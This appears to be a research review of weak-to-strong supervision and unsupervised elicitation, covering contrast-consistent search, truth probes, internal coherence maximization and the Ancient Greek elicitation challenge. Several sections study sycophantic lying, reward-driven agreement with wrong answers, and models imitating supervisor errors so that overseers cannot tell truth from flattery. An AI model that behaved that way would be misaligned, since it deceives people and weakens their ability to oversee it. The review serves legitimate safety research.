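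The most ambitious proposal for better labels was to search for the change in people's understanding that would make them best at predicting the footage, then have them use that understanding to label the hard cases. The breaker replies that the best way to predict footage may not use concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict what the camera would show but could not say whether the diamond was in the room.

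Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things a person or model uses to represent the world. Some mismatches are harmless. A person may think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translation then only requires finding the diamond among the points and checking which of the person's descriptions fits.

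A more difficult example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to three fixed rules. A hypothetical predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain changes in those counts with a short list of moving and flickering objects. To report on an object, a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that forms it, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern's. The rules people use to predict the object's behaviour grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a program that simulates people is simpler than one that translates for them.

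The researchers doubt that a superhuman model would differ from people as cleanly as this. They worry more about messy internal workings that people would not recognise as concepts. How often models form concepts that people can label is an empirical question.

Weak labels could not select the right concept in a model that has no single concept matching what the labelers mean. Suppose a model's knowledge of whether a drug is safe is spread across thousands of features, no single one of which means "safe". The model also represents what doctors would say about the drug, because it was trained on a great deal of medical writing. Labels from doctors would tend to select that prediction of their opinion. The doctors would see fluent answers in familiar words and could not tell whether those answers came from the model's own knowledge or from its prediction of what they would say.

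Sometimes it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI that represents viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill after a party, these people would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, since the word refers to whatever causes such outbreaks. But if someone had poisoned the guests, they would want it to answer that miasma was not the cause.

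They set such cases aside and focus on questions with an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood the situation, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that this may be enough for safety, because people mainly need to know whether they are safe and whether their instruments show what is really happening, and a model could answer that without teaching them its concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, so their proofs do not cover differing ontologies.

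### Knowledge missing from pretraining

Burns and colleagues named two main ways in which their experiments might make supervision look too easy. One is pretraining leakage, where the strong model's pretraining data contains a test task's answers, directly or indirectly. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ in some form. The strong models had therefore probably been trained on text by people who did the task much better than the weak supervisor. Human text cannot provide similar examples of superhuman performance.

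A superhuman model might acquire an ability without having seen it written down, for instance through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspect that such knowledge would be harder to elicit than knowledge the model had read in pretraining. They also suspect that having seen relevant text in pretraining helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, the few-shot prompting results are a poorer guide to superhuman models than the fine-tuning results.

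If the model never acquired the knowledge, labels can teach it only what the supervisors believe. Suppose engineers guess how a new alloy will age over fifty years, and nothing in the model's earlier training bears on the answer. Training the model on their guesses would average out some of their random errors but keep the errors they share. The model would then be more consistent than any of the engineers, and they might take this as a sign of hidden knowledge.

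The DINO image experiment partly addresses this concern, because those models never saw a category label in pretraining. A second student, built on a smaller DINO model, recovered more of its gap, with a PGR of 0.58. But the pictures contained the information needed to tell the categories apart, so the experiment does not cover knowledge that is missing from the data.

### Do students imitate their supervisors in practice?

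The other caveat is what Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. Superhuman models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, whereas the students in the experiments may have had no existing features for predicting a small model's answers. It would then be much easier for a superhuman model to mistakenly learn to imitate its human supervisors.

The main evidence against imitation is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. This is a case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on their training objective. The trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. It held without early stopping and also appeared in the training loss, which reflects how confident the student was. Earlier work on distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, had also found that models have difficulty matching each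 other's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so.

The students still copied their supervisors to some extent. With plain training, they in many cases agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of questions.

Burns and colleagues also tested a case in which the student could easily imitate its supervisors. They trained linear probes on a language model's activations on SciQ. The supervisors could use only some of the features in the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's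 original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as the calculation with 84 labels would predict.

In another test, they flipped the correct labels on the longest questions until the labels matched a real weak model's accuracy. Students learned this simple error much faster than the real model's errors. Label accuracy therefore matters less than how easily a student can predict which labels are wrong.

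The inverse-scaling result may therefore not carry over to human supervisors. The students had not been trained to predict small language models, so to imitate one, a student had to infer its behaviour from a few thousand labels. A model pretrained on human text has already been trained extensively to predict what people write, mistakes included, and larger models are generally better at it. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse the predictor's existing model of human behaviour. With human supervisors, the trend could therefore reverse, with larger students copying more errors.

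*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which weak-to-strong gains arise when the student cannot fit its supervisor's mistakes. So a model that could already predict human mistakes might learn to reproduce them almost at once.

Experiments with human labels are closer to the case of people supervising superhuman models. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used both small models and people working under time limits as unreliable supervisors. Models fine-tuned on the supervisors' example answers imitated their errors and performed well below what they could do when trained on correct answers. Training on the supervisors' comparisons between answers, a common next step, failed. Using the comparisons to improve the example answers worked better, including when the supervisors were people.

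Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, studied a case in which the prompt included the supervisor's opinion. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one-digit additions with a user's answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. Training also rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, by an amount that depended on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. After ordinary training, the rate of false agreement was about 48%, although a model of this size can presumably add single digits.

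The researchers then added an accurate description of the evaluator's suggestibility to each training prompt, and tested the model with a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. False agreement fell to about 22% on average. Six of the nine training runs improved strongly, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with the user. The model's false-agreement rate was 47% before any training, so the tendency to agree was already present and ordinary training failed to remove it. The method also depended on knowing how suggestible the evaluator was in each case, and people may not know this about their own judgement of superhuman work.

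## Does the truth stand out inside current models?

Much of the evidence on salience comes from linear probes. A probe trained on correct labels can distinguish true statements from false ones on many subjects, but one trained without correct labels often detects something other than truth.

### How easily can a probe read the right answer?

In the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, fine-tuning on weak labels raised the probes' accuracy from 72% to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on correct labels. The probes read only the model's last layer, and the original gap suggests that a linear probe could only partly recover the best available answer from that layer.

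After the fine-tuning on weak labels, the probes were also noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers, so the activations contained better information than the outputs. Burns and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on misleading cues, where models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers, yet a probe could still read the right concept from their activations.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the model had stored beforehand. Training on the weak labels may have made a stored concept more prominent or built a new one from stored parts, and either would raise the probe's score. The concept could also have been easy to read in an earlier layer, which the researchers did not examine.

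### What does a search without labels find?

Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to find the truth from its logical structure alone. It works as follows:

1. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both.
2. The researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This removes much of the signal from the last word itself.
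3. Training looks for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two texts add up to one and are not both near 50%.

For each question, training tries to reduce this penalty:

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text, respectively, are true. The trained probe sorts the questions into two groups but does not show which group has the answer "yes", so researchers check which choice is more accurate.

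Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get the lowest possible penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". A probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 for every "Banana" question, and do the reverse for every "Shed" question. Both parts of the penalty would be zero. A probe that tracked the truth but was only 95% sure would have a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, slightly worse than the probe that tracked the random word.

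The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three language models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared contrast-consistent search with two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

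In one experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Without the extra word, PCA, k-means and contrast-consistent search had all judged the reviews well. With it, their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, with 100% accuracy.

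A more realistic version added a character's randomly chosen opinion of the review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected something simpler than a belief, such as whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt.

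Another test left Alice's opinion on the question implicit. The prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and then asked for the topic of a new text. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given. PCA and k-means usually still gave the right topic, so the implicit opinion was a weaker distraction than an explicit one.

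Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers could still be read from the activations, though they were less prominent than the distraction.

These results weaken the argument that truth is easy to find because few other concepts share its structure. Collin Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features would pass the consistency test, so people could list them and identify the model's knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model predict internet text.

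By the earlier calculation, a long list of candidates need not be a serious problem if the label errors are independent. But the candidates most likely to share a human supervisor's systematic errors are the beliefs of groups of people, and more labels would not rule those out.

### Do more natural distractions have the same effect?

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data closer to what developers might face. Some methods used no labels, including contrast-consistent search, PCA and a form of prompting in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. This form of prompting is related to internal coherence maximization, the method used in the earlier test with poems about the sun, but takes less compute. Other methods relied on easy-to-hard generalization and trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also tried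 combining the two approaches and averaging the answers of many probes.

Their salience tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, without any training as an assistant. Each prompt gave a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. The researchers then added a feature unrelated to correctness:

- For sycophancy, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random.
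- For punctuation, one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- For tense, one solution was in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering the tense by at most 2. The researchers suggest that the opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately. In most text, a professor's opinion is also evidence about the answer, which makes it useful to a model in a way that exclamation marks are not.

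Another test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement was labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except averages of many PCA probes still matched political leaning better than correctness. The result was similar for online comments. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

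These tests show that asking for the right concept may not be enough to select it. The political result may overstate the problem, because a model of this size may not encode whether many of the claims are true, which would leave little factual knowledge for any method to find.

### What happens when the examples are lopsided or have no answer?

How much a concept stands out also depends on the examples used. If almost every program in a collection is safe, safety accounts for little of the variation among the programs, and a method that looks for variation may miss it. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware.

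The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which did not train on these examples. That probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

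More than half of the safe command sequences contained at least one step written by a weaker model, but none of the malicious ones did. A method could therefore have done fairly well by recognising which model wrote the steps.

Imbalanced training sets did not always hurt performance. On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search and PCA did at least as well when trained on only incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Both methods did much worse when trained on only correct solutions.

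The researchers also mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These opinions have no objectively correct answer, so a good method should give them middling scores and keep very high and very low scores for mathematics. The researchers measured this with relative confidence:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of mathematics scores, P is the set of scores on political opinions, Var is the variance and μ is the average. Relative confidence is 50% if the two sets of scores look identical and approaches 100% as the political scores cluster more tightly around the average mathematics score. If the averages are equal and the political scores have a tenth of the variance of the mathematics scores, relative confidence is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%.

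All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60% on the 70B model, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the political and mathematics scores had equal averages, 60% would mean that the political scores varied two-thirds as much as the mathematics scores.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes the low scores to two failures. Some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Others treated opinions as facts, and the repeated relabelling method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A supervisor who saw only the confident scores could mistake this for knowledge.

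Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. The weak-to-strong experiments trained students on thousands of labels about the task itself, and even faulty ones would probably have steered the model away from punctuation or political leaning. Canavan's results therefore apply most directly to methods that use no labels or only easy ones. They also suggest a risk for weak-to-strong training, because a professor's opinion or a political leaning could influence the human supervisor as well as the model.

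### Where do truth probes stop generalizing?

Developers who can label only some kinds of statement need the direction they find to work for other kinds too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote or adapted five kinds of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, a work of fiction or ethical judgement. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

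The same probes failed on sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a lie when the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth distinguished these lies from honest answers with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. This is an important failure for weak supervision because such lies closely resemble supervisor imitation.

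A probe trained on all the domains together, including the lies, did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contain directions that work across the domains, even though training a probe on any one domain didn't find them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

This supports part of the optimistic reading, since a linear probe could read the information from the model. But finding it took labelled examples of the model giving in to a user. The researchers obtained these by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion. Developers could do the same for questions that nobody can answer, but they could not prepare examples of a kind of deception that nobody had thought of.

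The researchers could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new domain. Their similarity measure, which gave more weight to the directions in which activations varied most, explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But the calculation requires labels from both domains, so developers cannot use it to predict transfer to a domain they are unable to label.

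It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction when it answers. Ying and colleagues shifted an 8-billion-parameter model's activations along different truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the specialised directions made the correct answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it slightly less likely. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised ones, useful for monitoring but not for changing what the model does.

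Difficulty also limits where the truth stands out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject the same and varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and their simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France."

Probes separated true and false statements of this kind almost perfectly from the fourth of the model's 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This would happen if a probe detected only whether the city and country matched, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who tested only simple statements could have chosen an early layer and wrongly concluded that the probe detected truth.

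Counting was harder. One task was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on this task, while one trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The model therefore represented the right answer fairly well, but the probe trained on the easier version learned the wrong direction.

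On arithmetic, probes did well with one operation and much worse with two or three. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums. In one version of the test, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on sums of the same kind. Better labels would not have helped that probe much, and the model may not have worked out the answer by the point where the researchers recorded its activations.

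Asking the model about correctness sometimes helped probes transfer. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", probes trained on one-operation and two-operation sums transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities. Without the question, the two-operation probe transferred poorly. But the question also changed the directions, so a probe trained without it sometimes failed when the question was present. Poulis and colleagues tested only linear probes, on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, and a more complex probe might find what theirs missed.

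### Why might truth fail to stand out?

One possible reason is that learning to predict text gives a model only a limited preference for truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced what it had read would assign the two solutions equal probability.

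Comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution exaggerates a model's preference for truth. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten errors. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single error, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the possible errors.

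When the errors were random, the largest main model (86 million parameters) assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, no model in the main experiment favoured the truth, and the correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. It fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The truth was favoured over one false rule of a different design, so consistency alone doesn't determine whether a false rule matches the truth.

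In larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. When the models could learn which error would appear, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they saw truth and falsehood equally often. In ordinary text, true statements are often more common and fit with many other facts, which should both help the truth stand out. But the result suggests that models would learn widely shared, consistent misconceptions much as they learn facts. Such misconceptions could also appear in a human supervisor's labels.

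### The Ancient Greek challenge

The probe studies used datasets assembled for testing. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan described a case from ordinary use in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*. While learning Ancient Greek with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, Filan noticed that it made mistakes on a beginner's fill-in-the-blank exercise. The model could correct the mistakes when given hints about them. Filan invited people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer from it, and later offered a prize of $100 and a textbook.

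The mistakes were in the accents, which change in Ancient Greek according to the words that follow. For example, the word for "island" is νῆσος, but it gains a second accent in νῆσός ἐστιν, "it is an island". Opus 4.6 made some of these changes but missed others.

In *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), Filan gave evidence that the model knew the rules. When he translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, it placed every accent correctly, though it got the form of the word for "not" wrong. The model could use its knowledge when it wrote Greek from scratch but not when it filled in blanks.

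Filan received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most people asked the model to check its work, or had it produce many answers and choose the best. Filan's impression was that these strategies did worse on average than giving the model only the exercise. The model almost never identified accents as something to check, and it never produced the correct form of some words, so choosing among its answers could not fix them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100 on a system that coordinated several copies of the model, and also failed.

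Agreement among models didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. One participant got an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and had Claude, ChatGPT and a second Gemini account check it. They all judged it correct, but one word still lacked its second accent under the rules Filan later published.

Filan thinks translating the passage into English and back would probably have worked, although nobody tried it. Someone who didn't know that accents were the problem would have had little reason to choose that method over others. One reader got a correct answer from Opus 4.6 by stressing that the grader was extremely strict, but that reader already knew the answer.

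A single exercise is limited evidence, and at least one person objected that filling in a blank normally means inserting the word unchanged. Filan replied that students have to change words elsewhere in the textbook and that the model already changed some accents. If the objection is right, part of the failure was a misunderstanding of the task, which the participants would also have had no way to notice.

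### Does greater capability make the truth more salient?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. It failed when Filan first tried it, but it solved the exercise in one attempt with a setting that lets the model reason before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro also solved it in one attempt, with a slightly reformatted word list. Filan guessed that Opus 4.7 was more capable in general and that it might also split Greek text into more convenient pieces. A reader compared the two Claude models and found that they split the Greek almost identically, which makes the second explanation less likely.

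This is good evidence that a more capable model can use knowledge that its predecessor had but failed to apply. Filan sees it as a reason to think that progress in capability could solve such problems. The malware test fits this view, since the same easy-to-hard method did much better on the 70B model than on the 8B.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. Ying and colleagues measured how well probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying in Llama models before and after assistant training. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 8B and 70B models before assistant training, but afterward it fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. Assistant training had moved the representation of these lies further from other kinds of falsehood, and the larger model was affected almost as much as the smaller one. The researchers think this may help explain why models become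 more sycophantic after such training.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more powerful models to be better at simulating other people's beliefs, and these simulated beliefs would pass the same consistency tests as the model's own knowledge. A more capable model might therefore represent both the truth and its supervisor's opinion more clearly, and whether a weak pointer works would depend on which one training finds first. None of these studies measured how the balance between the two changes as models improve, and the probe studies all used models from 2024 or earlier.

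The Greek exercise also became easier relative to the model, since it was a beginner's task and Opus 4.7 had more than enough ability to solve it. A superhuman model would probably apply most of the knowledge that earlier models had failed to apply, but it could also have new knowledge that it used only in some contexts. Filan noticed the gap in Opus 4.6 because a week of study had taught him what the right answer looked like. People supervising a superhuman model would be like his participants, who could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

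## What do the closest tests of supervising a better model show?

The experiments closest to supervising a superhuman model each reproduce one part of that situation. In one, people supplied the labels for a task the model was better at than they were. In others, the student was a commercial model, or had never seen a label during pretraining. The most ambitious was an attempt to do without a supervisor.

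### How does internal coherence maximization work?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels the model generates itself. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, because labels that follow a single concept, such as mathematical correctness, should make each other easier to predict.

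Each possible set of labels gets a score:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled examples, where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. To calculate each term of the sum, a program hides one label, prompts the model with the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is called mutual predictability. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true. The weight α usually starts at 50.

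The paper illustrates the score with four statements about which behavior is more harmless. Two make opposite claims about lying and honesty, and two make opposite claims about hacking unit tests and writing correct code. Labels in favor of honesty and correct code are consistent with each other and get a high score. Labels in favor of honesty and hacking are less consistent. Labels in favor of lying and hacking would also be consistent, but a pretrained model assigns them a lower probability.

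The penalty for contradictions rules out a trivial solution in which every label is "true" and each one is therefore easy to predict from the rest. When the researchers removed the penalty, the search almost always reached this solution on one dataset but rarely did on another.

A thousand yes-or-no examples have about 10³⁰¹ possible labellings, so no program can try them all. ICM searches as follows:

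1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. If the total score rises, the program keeps the change. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
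5. After many repetitions, the developer fine-tunes the model on the final labels.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program escape from poor starting labels. When α is 50, a change that lowers the sum of log-probabilities by 0.1 lowers the score by 5 points. With the published settings, the program would keep such a change about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

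The researchers tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. ICM reached 68.0% at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for labels from one person per comparison. Contrast-consistent search, which relies on logical consistency alone, scored between 53% and 67% on the three tasks.

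The TruthfulQA result is some evidence against the pessimistic reading, because popular misconceptions are also consistent with one another and the search could have settled on them. However, these misconceptions are well known, so the pretraining text probably included corrections.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026) that the consistency check also revealed some of the answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London and Saint Petersburg. The check used the correct labels to group answers, so these two had to receive the same label. A model that knew London was wrong therefore had to reject Saint Petersburg too, even if it was unsure about Saint Petersburg. Removing the check made the TruthfulQA results only moderately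 worse, so this flaw probably explains a small part of them.

### Can a model do better than the people who label its data?

The model had a clear advantage over people in one task, guessing an author's gender. Each example was a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the goal was to say which the man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers knew the answers.

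Five people recruited online were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. Llama 3.1 70B was right about 80% of the time when its prompt contained ICM's labels, the same as with correct labels. It did worse with people's labels, which were right for 53.8% of the 48 pairs used.

This comparison is limited evidence against human supervision, because it doesn't show whether a large number of weak human labels would have worked. If people's errors are independent, a label that is right 53.8% of the time carries at most about 0.004 bits of information. All 48 labels together carry at most about 0.2 bits, which is too little to choose reliably between even two concepts. Choosing among 1,024 concepts would take at least 2,400 such labels.

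There may also have been little to elicit. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test with a different prompt format, the model scored about 75% with no examples and about 78% with many correctly labelled ones. They were not sure why their score with no examples was 10 points higher than in the original test, but the original prompts ended with a stray space, which may have hurt performance.

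Gender prediction still reproduces an important part of supervising a superhuman model, since the model was better at the task than the people giving the labels. But those people fully understood the question, even though they were bad at answering it.

The researchers designed the test with poems about the sun to be impossible. The model did not know what people wanted, and ICM did no better than guessing. An unsupervised method can only find the model's own understanding of the question, so people still need to supply labels or instructions when they mean something else.

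### Can developers train an assistant without human labels?

The same paper also tested ICM on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Comparisons between long answers do not all fit in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of the method. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part and had it relabel the remaining part. They repeated this for each part over several rounds. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident about.

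The researchers labelled 5,000 comparisons this way, using only the description that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's human labels are particularly good for mathematics and code, where answers are more clear-cut.

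The accuracy of the reward models themselves was less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 comparisons, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, covering chat and mathematics, the model trained on human labels scored 66%, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance. Training on human labels therefore instilled or elicited something that ICM's search for coherence missed.

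ICM slightly outperformed the same number of human labels with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's first account of the method, in June 2025, also reported that a Haiku-based assistant trained with ICM beat one trained with human supervision. ICM's advantage disappeared with Claude 4 Sonnet, although it should have grown if stronger models needed less supervision. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers still expect unsupervised methods to beat human supervision once models are broadly superhuman.

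This ICM test is the closest to how developers train models, and it had no fixed list of correct answers for the assistant to match. But another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, graded the assistants. If that model learned mainly from human preferences, it could not have recognised an answer that was better than people could appreciate.

### How much does the search for coherence add?

Much simpler methods get most of ICM's benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues tested ICM's components separately on the same datasets. The simplest, a prompt with a few examples randomly labelled half "true" and half "false", recovered 53–93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones.

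When judging helpfulness, the model scored within one percentage point as well with a single randomly labelled example as with correctly labelled ones. On school mathematics, it scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must have gained from seeing what the task looked like. This makes the result unusually clean evidence of elicitation.

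The most useful components were bootstrapping (the repeated relabelling that Canavan and colleagues used in their tests of salience) and the check for contradictions. Together, they recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues describe bootstrapped labels as about as accurate as ICM's. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 on four high-end chips because each step rechecks every label so far.

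*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods as different as ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models give similar results because they all optimise, exactly or approximately, the joint probability of the model's answers. It proves that this optimisation works when the model's prior expectations closely match the process that generated the data. A model pretrained on human text might meet this condition for school mathematics but not for a subject on which people are consistently wrong.

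Suppose that on 100 such questions the model could predict each popular answer from the others with 95% confidence, but each true answer with only 80% confidence. The popular answers would then have an advantage of about 25 bits, which is equivalent to odds of roughly 30 million to 1. The methods could therefore select a coherent human mistake over the truth, even though no human supplied a label. Shrivastava and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason not to expect their methods to elicit superhuman knowledge.

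They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness comparisons, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. On gender prediction, it peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same, and other groups reported similar problems. Someone with the correct answers could stop the search when accuracy peaked, but a developer supervising a superhuman model would not know when that was.

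The match with correct labels also held only for small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to nearly chance. The researchers think the additional correct labels taught the model something new. If so, the earlier results show that ICM can elicit about as much as 2,000 correct labels can, but not that it elicits everything the model could learn to do.

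### How did AI agents recover almost the whole gap?

The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, reintroduced the weak supervisor. Each of its nine agents started from a different, loosely worded research direction. The agents ran their own experiments, shared code and findings, and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

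Many of the agents' methods compared the weak labels with signals from the student itself. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find a probe on the student's activations, then gave more weight to training examples where the probe agreed with the weak label. It then adjusted the student so that its preference didn't depend on the order of the two answers. The method worked despite known problems with contrast-consistent search on its own, perhaps because the weak labels helped pick out the right concept.

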